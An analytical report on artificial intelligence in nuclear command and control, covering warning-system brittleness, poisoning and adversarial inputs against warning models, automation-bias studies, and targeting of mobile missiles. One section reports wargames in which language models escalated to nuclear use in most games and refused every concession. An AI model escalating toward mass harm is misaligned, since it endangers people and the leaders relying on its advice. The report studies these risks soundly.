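Developers can train a model to recognise launches using many recordings of missile tests and space launches. But all of those launches were harmless, so the recordings cannot teach a model to tell an attack from a test. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and early tracking seemed to show one heading for the United States. The sensors had correctly detected a real missile, but officers needed to know why the Soviet Union had fired it. Answering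 that depends on political and military context, which Agahi points out AI systems may lack.

Engineers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, for instance by modelling how a new rocket burns. Hruby and Miller think this will be necessary for hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and have left few public or private records, but they consider it no substitute for large amounts of real data. A simulation contains only what engineers know to include, so one built for the Thule radar in 1960 would have left out the echoes from the Moon that caused a false alarm there that year.

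Machine-learning systems can fail suddenly on unfamiliar inputs, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Rule-based software is also brittle in cases that no rule covers, and the Soviet reflection filter failed without any machine learning. Hruby and Miller note that machine learning usually handles more conditions if it has enough training data. But a model may give a confident answer in conditions it can't handle, much as the Thule system did.

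Engineers cannot easily determine by testing how often this would happen. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system raises a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 10,000, they would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Replaying old recordings would be faster, but those contain only conditions that have already occurred.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article, makes the stronger claim that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 simulation for a real attack, because a realistic simulation supplies everything the sensors would report during an attack. A model trained on simulated attacks might even have been especially confident. But the claim depends on which data the AI receives, because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing in 1979. An AI that read only NORAD's processed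 data would probably have been fooled, while one that also received the raw sensor data could have detected the contradiction, as the officers did.

### Deceiving the sensor or the model

An opponent could try to corrupt the training data (poisoning) or craft an input that makes a trained model misclassify it. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* that either could distort early-warning analysis, and that the tampering could go unnoticed because large models are opaque. Hruby and Miller add that an attacker might hide a real launch, or a third party might fake one as a diversion.

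A nuclear-armed rival has little reason to make its opponent believe that missiles are on the way, so hiding a launch is the more plausible aim for a state. Deceiving the sensors physically would be difficult, because the attacker would have to disguise both the rocket's heat and its radar track, and could not rehearse against the real system without risking discovery. Tampering with the software that combines the heat and radar data might be easier, because one change could affect how the system treats both. Combining sensors in a single model can therefore expose them to a shared error, even though they work on different physical principles.

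### How much time could better fusion save?

The main argument for taking these risks is that machine learning could give decision-makers more time to think. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes faster processing of satellite, radar and other data as potentially stabilising for this reason. In Blair's American timeline, three minutes pass between the satellite's detection and the warning teams' report. Software that did this work instantly could add at most three minutes to the seven he allows the president for deliberation, which would be a substantial gain.

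Faster analysis could also help officers dismiss a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster. On 3 June 1980 the officers doubted the data within minutes, but the incident lasted about half an hour, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target.

Saving more than a few minutes would mean acting before the radar confirms the launch. Hruby and Miller describe a system that could combine satellite data and predict an attack before any ground radar detects it. For hypersonic missiles, which fly low and appear on radar late, they think a state might rely on satellites alone and check different kinds of space sensor against each other. Whether that is as safe as waiting for radar depends on how many errors those sensors share. Hypersonic missiles also force a choice between speed and accuracy,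 because a model predicts the target better the longer it tracks the flight.

A state could use faster software and still keep an independent check. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber force at any indication of a missile attack. Hart and Goldwater report that he was then instructed, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. An officer with an AI-generated picture could make the same comparison only if the separate sensor data were still displayed and automation bias did not stop him from looking at them.

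## What happens when software advises the people who decide?

Once officers judge that an alarm may be real, someone has to turn sensor tracks and intelligence reports into something a leader can act on within minutes. When there is far more data than anyone could read, decision-support software can select what to show on the screen and summarise the rest. It can estimate what the adversary intends, for instance whether a handful of missiles is an accident or the start of a larger attack. It can also rank the possible responses.

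Some of this work is much easier to check than the rest. A later radar track can correct a predicted impact point within minutes. An analyst could compare a summary with the original reports, though staff use summaries in a crisis because they have no time to read the reports themselves. An estimate of intent has no comparable check, because its accuracy depends on what a few people in another capital are thinking.

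### How a ranking can settle the choice

Suppose that software scores each response to a reported attack from 0 to 1 on the damage it would do to enemy forces and on its chance of avoiding further escalation. If w is the weight that the designers give to damage, then

Score = w × damage + (1 − w) × chance of avoiding escalation

The values below are invented.

| Response | Damage | Chance of avoiding escalation | Score if w = 0.7 | Score if w = 0.3 |
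| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large strike now | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Limited strike now | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Wait and contact the adversary | 0 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

If the screen shows only two options, a weight of 0.7 removes waiting and a weight of 0.3 removes the large strike. Someone would have set the weight months or years earlier, without knowing about this crisis. The president could still order a response that isn't on the screen, but may not realise anything is missing.

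An estimate of the adversary's intent can have the same effect. Suppose the software infers that the adversary intends to keep attacking and lowers its estimate of the chance that waiting will avoid escalation from 0.8 to 0.2. The score for waiting then falls to 0.14, even with the lower weight on damage, and waiting drops from first place to last.

Human planners also leave options off the short lists they give a president, but the president can ask them why. If software scores the options with a formula, an inspector can at least find the number that sets each factor's weight and argue about it beforehand. A language model that drafts the options has no such number to inspect.

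### Following the machine, and refusing to

In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to the crews' habit of leaving it on automated settings. The crews' reliance on those settings is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Psychologists call the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's sound advice, algorithm aversion.

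Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment to find out who makes which mistake, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. Participants looked at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

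Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Among those advised by AI, the paper estimates that people with the least knowledge and experience of the technology switched 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. People seem to become more trusting of AI when they know a little about it and more careful when they know a lot. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. People followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but an untested AI more often than an untested human.

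Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because a participant who switched may have been correcting a real mistake. A further analysis comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among participants who did badly in practice rounds, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent, which suggests that training could help.

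Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as participants by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft, and that they have no reason to expect such people to differ from other adults at this task. That defence works for a radar operator but is weaker for a president, who would have advisers and would face a far less clear-cut question than whose aircraft is in a picture. The participants also risked nothing by being wrong. Still, a leader who has used a chatbot but never studied how one works probably resembles the middle group, which relied on the AI most.

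### Advice that agrees

The European Leadership Network tested decision support in a setting closer to nuclear command. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where groups of younger specialists, including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had only diplomacy, intelligence updates and discussion. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. In the third, software also warned the groups where bias might be affecting their decisions, but made no recommendations.

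Participants trusted the AI selectively. When its output matched what a group already believed, members took it as support. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When it contradicted them, they were more likely to set it aside than to examine it. Few groups described stopping to ask what assumptions were built into the model or how they would detect an error in it. Some participants also worried that leaders might take greater risks after a confident forecast, such as a low probability of war.

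Selective trust in software can make a leader more confident without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose a leader judges correctly 70 per cent of the time whether an attack is real, the software does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 62 per cent of cases, and when they agree they are right about 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the software is right about 63 per cent of the time. A leader who always followed the software would be right 80 per cent of the time. One who accepted its advice only when it matched their own judgement would never change a decision, so they would still be right 70 per cent of the time but feel much surer in most cases. If the software had learned from the same doctrine as the leader and made the same mistakes, even the extra confidence would be unjustified.

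The workshop's findings are suggestive rather than conclusive. Pogrebna and Paul do not report the number of participants or any scores for the three rounds. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so participants had already been through the crisis twice when the bias warnings appeared. Many of the findings are also participants' reflections on how real leaders would behave, not observations of real leaders.

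Many experts in earlier ELN exercises preferred traditional systems, which is compatible with the selective trust at this workshop. People can reject AI when choosing equipment and still rely on its output in a crisis when it supports what they want to do. A government could therefore overestimate how much protection its officials' scepticism provides.

The Institute for Security and Technology held a larger exercise in Washington on 10 April 2025 with more than 60 people from policy, the military and technology (*Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields*, 2025). According to the institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, participants considered strategic warning, adaptive targeting and decision support in four imagined worlds, named AI Stability Zone, AI Arms Race, Human Controlled Stability and Asymmetric Instability. The worlds differed in how far states had integrated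 AI, how they governed it and how closely people supervised it. The invented scenarios let participants speak without disclosing secrets.

The organisers fixed the amount of AI in each world beforehand, so the exercise could reveal risks that experts might otherwise overlook but could not measure how AI changes decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* makes a similar distinction and calls for more experimental wargames, in which researchers observe how people and machines work together under pressure.

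The Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2025* recounts an exercise that exposed another problem. As the organisers pushed AI tools deeper into the decision-making, industry participants looked to the former government officials to use the tools decisively. The officials replied that industry had the expertise, and that they themselves found the tools unfamiliar and untrustworthy. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests a difficulty that the aircraft experiment could not capture, which is that the people who understand the decision in a real command post may not understand the software, and its makers may not be there.

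### Language models in command

Researchers have also had language models play wargames themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

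Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all. The models led two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more severe than the one the model chose.

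By Payne's count, models used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made extreme moves that simulated accidents then escalated to all-out war, although some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice.

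The 95 per cent figure needs careful interpretation, partly because Payne counts every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on the scale as crossing the threshold, including two that are only threats. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Threats against cities gained little until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The scenarios encouraged escalation too. One included a warning that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another, about the overthrow of the government, included the statement that "all options must be considered".

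Payne answers the related objection that the Cold War setting shaped the results by noting that the models behaved very differently in the same setting. In a scenario about keeping allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that models differ, but much weaker evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use under rules that did not reward it. For nuclear-armed states, the difference between models may matter more than the overall rate, because two governments with the same doctrine could receive quite different advice if they had bought different software.

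GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed with the scenario. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models but six of its eight games with a deadline, where it escalated far more. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, all six would have landed in deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. But the deadline games also used different and more threatening stories, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. Either way, a government that tested a model only in slow crises might badly misjudge its advice in a fast one.

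By October 2026 all three models were at least a generation behind their makers' best. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Payne used dated from May 2025, and even then Sonnet and Flash were not their makers' largest models. Newer models are more capable but not necessarily more restrained. GPT-5.2 was newer than Claude Sonnet 4, and it escalated further in some games and much less in others. Only repeating the games with current models would show whether they are more restrained.

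### Playing a leader and briefing one

No human took part in Payne's games. Payne instructed the models to act as leaders with particular personalities, one of them described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and each model had to commit to a single action. A model that briefs a president would write for people who could question it, ignore it or ask for another option. Payne notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to have a role in work such as selecting targets and assessing escalation.

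The forecasts in his games come closer to that role, because an adviser would also estimate an opponent's next move. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, on a scale that ran up to 1,000. GPT-5.2 managed 59 per cent and Gemini 51 per cent. In 6 to 11 per cent of forecasts, depending on the model, the opponent's move was at least 200 points more severe than predicted. In one of these cases, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but it forecast only another threat. The game ended in all-out nuclear war that turn.

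Officers reading a briefing with both the warning and the forecast might have acted on the warning, or they might have read only the forecast, particularly if software had shortened the briefing. How a model's advice would affect a crisis therefore depends on the people working with the model, and these games leave them out. Human exercises include them, but no exercise can reproduce the fear, exhaustion and responsibility of a real nuclear crisis.

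### Could software slow a crisis down?

The same abilities could help leaders hold back. Pogrebna and Paul argue that well-designed software could make people state their assumptions, present alternatives and simulate how events might otherwise unfold. A useful system might always list waiting as an option, show how much time was left before each response became impossible, and show which observation would most change its estimate of intent. In the invented ranking above, showing all three options would prevent the weight from hiding one.

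Software could do much of this work before a crisis. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a researcher describes running a language model hundreds of times through scenarios of American nuclear strategy, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The model works from a selected body of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and must explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. The aim is to explore possibilities rather than predict events. Planners might discover, for example, that a plan works only if the adversary interprets a limited strike as limited. But every run of the same model can share the same blind spot, so hundreds of runs are not equivalent to the judgments of hundreds of independent experts.

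In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a coming attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it described the crisis as an extremely dangerous spiral but still chose to fire several tactical nuclear weapons. If Claude had been an adviser rather than a player, someone else would at least have received that warning.

Selective trust is an obstacle here too, because leaders who want to act may dismiss a warning about their own bias as readily as any other advice they dislike. One precaution would be to follow the order used in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, where participants answered before seeing the machine's answer. If advisers recorded their judgements first and the software then showed where its assessment differed, the difference would be harder to overlook, and nobody could later mistake the machine's assessment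 for their own. A leader's staff could do this for every important assessment in a crisis lasting days, but in the ten-minute case they might have time for only one, ideally whether the attack is real.

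## What does faster retargeting do to the other side's forces?

If leaders decide to retaliate, their staff must know which weapons still work and which targets are worth hitting. American planners work out most of this long before a crisis. The president's guidance sets out what the forces must be able to destroy. Planners then pick sites from a catalogue, choose aim points, assign weapons using the damage-expectancy arithmetic described earlier, and space out the arrivals so that one explosion does not destroy the next warhead.

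For most of the Cold War, planners put this work into one large plan that took many months to revise. A president could choose among its options, but staff could have added little to them in a war that might last hours. Saltini and colleagues say the older options relied on fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics. They expect AI tools to generate and re-rank options continuously as intelligence arrives, and note that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the command system's essential functions. The speed of the current American system is secret.

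Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher at a site planners had listed as empty. Software adds the launcher to the target database and ranks it against the other targets by threat, importance and position. It then searches for a weapon that could reach the launcher, perhaps one assigned to a less important target, and proposes the change. Targeting officers check the proposal, a commander approves it, and the command network carries the new data to the forces. On American ships and submarines, a shared computer network called CANES can pass the data straight to the systems that need it, without the crew transferring it by hand. This removes a source of delay and copying errors, but it would also speed up the delivery of a wrong location.

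### Replanning after losses

A state can use adaptive targeting to repair its own plan after an attack. Suppose it has ten warheads, each assigned to a different target, and an attack destroys six of them at random. Under the original plan, the four surviving warheads would on average cover only 1.6 of the four most important targets. Staff who can reassign those warheads can cover all four targets. The state can then ride out an attack with a smaller arsenal and has less reason to fire early.

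In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi suggests that AI could also track targets that a nearby explosion had already destroyed, which people would struggle to do during a nuclear war. Information about the state's own forces is the weak point, because a submerged submarine cannot report over its one-way radio link that it has survived.

A state needs little new information about the enemy to retaliate against bases and factories, which do not move, but to hunt an opponent's mobile weapons it must know where they are now. The same software could rank targets and reassign weapons for either purpose, so an opponent who learns that a state has bought it cannot tell which one the state intends.

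### How far a launcher can drive

If a launcher drives at speed v for time t after the last sighting, it may be anywhere in a circle of area

A = π × (v × t)²

Suppose a launcher can drive at 50 km/h in any direction. If a satellite sees it every 30 minutes, it can travel 25 km between sightings, so just before the next one it may be anywhere in an area of about 1,960 square kilometres. With sightings every 5 minutes, that area is about 55 square kilometres, about a thirty-sixth as large.

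A weapon also takes time to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, give flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles and hours for cruise missiles. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive a new target location in flight, because an opponent might interfere with the link or divert the warhead. The table adds a 30-minute flight to the example and assumes that one warhead destroys any launcher within a 50-square-kilometre area.

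| Time between sightings | Weapon's travel time | Area the launcher may be in | Fewest warheads to cover it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 min | none (already overhead) | 55 km² | 2 |
| 30 min | none (already overhead) | 1,960 km² | 40 |
| 5 min | 30 min | 2,670 km² | 54 |
| 30 min | 30 min | 7,850 km² | 158 |

With the 30-minute missile, more frequent sightings shrink the area only about threefold. Better tracking is much more dangerous to a launcher when the attacker has weapons nearby. Vaddi suggests that a conventional weapon circling in the region could take over such targets, which might let the United States keep fewer nuclear weapons. The state that owns the launcher might find that weapon more alarming than a nuclear missile, because an enemy could use it without crossing the nuclear threshold.

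A mobile launcher is easier to target when it is confined to one road, because it can only be somewhere along that line. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if it could use several roads or leave them. PreVAIL, a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory, uses machine learning and road maps to predict where a vehicle will be before a sensor finds it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) compares this to Uber sending cars to districts it expects to be busy. Unlike Uber's customers, however, a launcher's crew is trying not to be found and can choose its roads at random.

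### Recognising the launcher

A satellite image is useful only once someone finds the launcher in it. If satellites pass every 5 minutes but analysts need 25 minutes to find the launcher, their information is up to 30 minutes old and the search area is back to 1,960 square kilometres. Software that found the launcher in one minute would cut the area to about 79 square kilometres.

Data fusion matters because any single type of sensor leaves long gaps in coverage. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that both are present over land for about 30 per cent of all hours. Using weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the year. Even in good weather, the 21 SkySat satellites of the company Planet could photograph a given place only about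 six times a day in 2024, and a launcher can drive 200 km in the four hours between passes. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and other satellites can locate radio transmitters. Software then has to match a radar echo, a truck in a photograph and a radio signal to the same vehicle.

The software must also reject almost every other vehicle. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if it mistook 0.01 per cent of them for launchers, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. They also describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. That result dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved since. The program's overconfidence is the more lasting concern, because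 a commander would have to rely on such a program's own estimate when deciding how many weapons to fire.

### Hiding from better sensors

A state can cheaply make its mobile launchers harder to target. If it deployed nine convincing decoys for each launcher, an attacker would need ten times as many warheads. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could now produce hundreds of decoy radio transmissions. If a launcher enters a tunnel, the attacker must watch every exit. Forests and mountains can also block the attacker's view.

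Attacks on satellites lengthen the time between sightings. If an opponent destroyed half of an evenly spaced constellation, that time would double and the search area would quadruple. But large constellations of small satellites are harder to thin out because their owner can launch replacements dozens at a time.

A state can also save its best countermeasures for a war. In 1991, incoming missiles broke up in flight, and the debris confused the software of American Patriot defences. Engineers had to modify the software eleven times. An attacker trying to destroy a nuclear arsenal would not have time for such fixes, and would need to find nearly every weapon. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, its chance of destroying all 20 would be only about 36 per cent.

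### The dispute over mobile missiles

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that accurate weapons and better remote sensing have made nuclear forces around the world much more vulnerable, because hardening and concealment protect them less than they once did. AI strengthens their case because a shortage of analysts to examine all the images has helped keep launchers hidden, and AI can examine the images that analysts can't get to.

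MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, is more reassuring. In his simulations, tracking launchers by radar required at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and the launchers' owner could defeat the system with measures that were cheap or already available. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a planned American radar system could follow China's launchers persistently, though he did not think they were guaranteed to survive against an American arsenal that large.

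The argument about cost has weakened. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. Small commercial ones now cost $5 million to $10 million each, according to Fetter and Sankaran, but survey about one-hundredth as much ground per orbit. By that crude measure, 2,100 small satellites would match the 21 large ones for $10 billion to $21 billion. Picking out slow-moving vehicles would still take larger antennas or more satellites. The argument about countermeasures has held up better, because lower satellite costs don't make disguised lorries easier to identify.

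The 2026 US and Israeli bombing of Iran, which has no nuclear weapons but many mobile missiles, offers some evidence. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports Western assessments that Iran spread its launchers across the country and kept moving them, which slowed their destruction. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that many of the sites hit were probably decoys and that Iran could sometimes return launchers to use within hours. The Pentagon disputes this, saying that it struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks and that Iran's forces will be ineffective for years.

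If the intelligence assessments are right, even an attacker with control of the air and weeks to search can miss many launchers. A nuclear attacker could probably destroy more of them, because each warhead would destroy a far larger area around a suspected position, but it would have to do so before the surviving launchers fired.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than lorry-mounted missiles. Fetter and Sankaran report that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if the submarine's approximate location were already known. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects it only ten times further away. Quantum sensors might extend the range of magnetic detection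 from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. Even with a detection range of 5 km, scanning that area once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft in constant operation, or 100,000 underwater drones.

Chris McGuire, a former American official who appears with Vaddi on ChinaTalk, is nevertheless "profoundly worried". He thinks AI will need much less signal to pick a submarine out of the noise, and that the United States cannot count on hiding its submarines even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think the oceans will become transparent soon, and expects AI to also help submarines avoid detection.

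AI can extract a faint signal only if one reaches a sensor, and Fetter and Sankaran's figures suggest that a slow, deep submarine gives distant sensors very little to detect. But those figures are for a search of the whole patrol area. A hunter that detected a submarine leaving port and followed it would have far less ocean to search. A navy with one base and few submarines therefore has more reason to worry than the United States.

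### Left of launch

American officials use "left of launch" for attempts to stop missiles before they leave the ground. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, and reports that it now covers cyberattacks and sabotage as well as strikes on launchers. AI could provide the warning that such operations need. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* recounts a 2018 Reuters report on secret Pentagon research to anticipate launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

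The New Republic credits left-of-launch methods with hampering North Korean missile tests during the Obama administration. That is hard to confirm, because new missiles often fail without sabotage. The magazine also reports that an AI product from Rhombus Power, an Air Force contractor, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent accuracy is almost no evidence of how well the software predicts nuclear launches, which are so rare that it could miss every one and keep the same score. Rhombus officials say the company has also helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan, by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it might have resembled.

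Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyberattacks would tempt a state to start a nuclear war, because such attacks are difficult to test against an opponent's real systems in peacetime, though a state that had already decided to attack might use them to weaken the retaliation. They also warn that in a crisis, an intrusion meant only to collect intelligence could look like the start of a first strike. Physical attacks carry a similar risk. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation.

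### Reacting before the tracking works

States may react to the possibility of tracking long before anyone achieves it, because they order submarines and missiles that must survive for decades and they cannot inspect a rival's best sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that a state wants ten launchers to survive an attack. If it believes the attacker would destroy half its launchers, it needs 20. If it comes to believe the attacker would destroy 80 per cent, it needs 50. Its rival would then have to plan for 30 more launchers, even if the belief were wrong.

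Vaddi thinks that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. He also says a promise not to develop tracking would be hard to obtain, because the United States wants its rivals to have secure forces in peacetime but would want to find and destroy those forces in a nuclear war.

A state that can't wait for new launchers can send its existing ones out of their bases earlier in a crisis. An opponent's software may classify the departure as preparation to fire. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an opponent able to detect only those preparations, but not follow launchers once they had left, might still see a reason to strike the launchers while they were still in their garages.

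## How is the United States bringing AI into its system?

Critics have periodically called for limits on the American president's sole authority to start or stop the use of nuclear weapons. Admiral Richard Correll, who has commanded STRATCOM since December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), supported the current arrangement in written answers for his October 2025 nomination hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). He also opposed a no-first-use pledge and any reduction in the alert level of the land-based missiles. Keeping those missiles on alert preserves the president's option of launching them under attack. That option leaves little time for a decision, which makes faster software attractive.

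Much of the equipment behind that option is old. *On the Precipice*, Hays's (2026) report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a command architecture from the 1960s with many analogue components that the Pentagon is only now replacing with digital ones. Until the replacements work, the armed forces must also maintain the old equipment. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites an official estimate that the country's nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years. Correll's answers mention progress on a new airborne command post and new communications satellites. Digital equipment produces the data that machine learning needs, so the replacement programme gives engineers an opportunity to add AI. Hays warns that it also creates vulnerabilities to cyberattack that the analogue equipment did not have.

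### Who could add AI to the system

No single office would decide how to bring AI into NC3. STRATCOM's commander sets requirements and engineering standards for the whole of NC3, but the Air Force, the Navy and several defence agencies buy and run the equipment. One Air Force command is responsible for 68 per cent of the nuclear command and control systems. If STRATCOM and a service disagree about a system, the dispute can go to a council of senior officials and then to the deputy secretary of defense. Correll told the Senate that this arrangement has consolidated responsibilities once dispersed across the Pentagon, but Hays thinks too many of them remain divided.

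Missile warning supports Hays's view. US Space Command runs the sensors and the system that combines their data, while STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. An AI tool for sorting radar tracks could therefore enter the system through Space Command. STRATCOM, which has promised to keep a human in the loop, would have to rely on certification and end-to-end tests to learn how the tool behaves.

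AI could also reach nuclear commanders through the networks they share with conventional forces. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is a Pentagon strategy for connecting the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. A later version, CJADC2, adds allies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and that AI is central to the second. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3.

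Integration might only give nuclear orders extra routes to the forces, making them more likely to get through. It might also let STRATCOM's staff see the outputs of software elsewhere in the network. If that software classified a fleet leaving port as preparation for war, nuclear planners might see the classification without the evidence for it, even though nobody had installed AI in a nuclear system. Outsiders cannot tell how far either kind of integration has gone. In 2025, GAO was still recommending that the Pentagon create a framework to guide its CJADC2 investments and measure their progress.

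### Reported uses, from warning to cybersecurity

Publicly reported AI work in the American system ranges from software that officers use every day to intentions stated in a speech. The table sorts the main examples, including several from earlier sections, by how far along they are.

| Function | Reported use | Stage | Link to nuclear command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Pathfinder, which combines data from over 300 sensors for NORAD | Deployed | Close, since NORAD also assesses missile attacks |
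| Warning | Machine learning to remove false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Intended for missile warning |
| Warning | Software to find connections between satellite, radar and other data | Proposed in September 2026 | Intended for warning |
| Decision support | AI to speed up human decisions at STRATCOM | Proposed in 2025 | Direct |
| Targeting | AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran | Deployed | Conventional |
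| Targeting | PreVAIL, which predicts where a vehicle will drive | Military research | None published |
| Communications | Diagnostics for NC3 equipment | Reported, stage unclear | Direct |
| Cybersecurity | AI to protect NC3 networks | Under way, stage unclear | Direct |

Correll wants to make warnings more accurate by adding data from "non-traditional" sensors, which are outside the established warning system. He did not mention AI when discussing these sensors. But every extra source gives officers more data to compare in the same few minutes, which would increase the demand for software to compare it.

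The United States has stated its intent most explicitly for decision support. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to accelerate human decision-making. In the same passage, which Hays quotes, Cotton also asked for data scientists and described opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear architecture. This suggests the architecture contained little machine learning at the time.

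Correll's public remarks do not show how much has changed since. He did not mention AI in any of his eleven written answers about NC3. The one AI-related project he described is for electronic warfare, and would give operators a fuller picture of who is using which radio frequencies. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reported from the command's 2026 symposium that Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, next to the modernisation of NC3. He may have meant AI inside NC3, but listing the two together doesn't establish that. His silence in public testimony is also weak evidence that AI is absent from NC3, because the details would be secret.

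Evidence that the United States uses AI in targeting comes from conventional war. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Nuclear planning may not stay separate from such tools. Correll wants plans that integrate nuclear and conventional forces, and conventional weapons that can hit distant, urgent targets without nuclear escalation. If planners used AI to find targets for the conventional part of a joint plan, its results would partly determine which targets were left for nuclear weapons.
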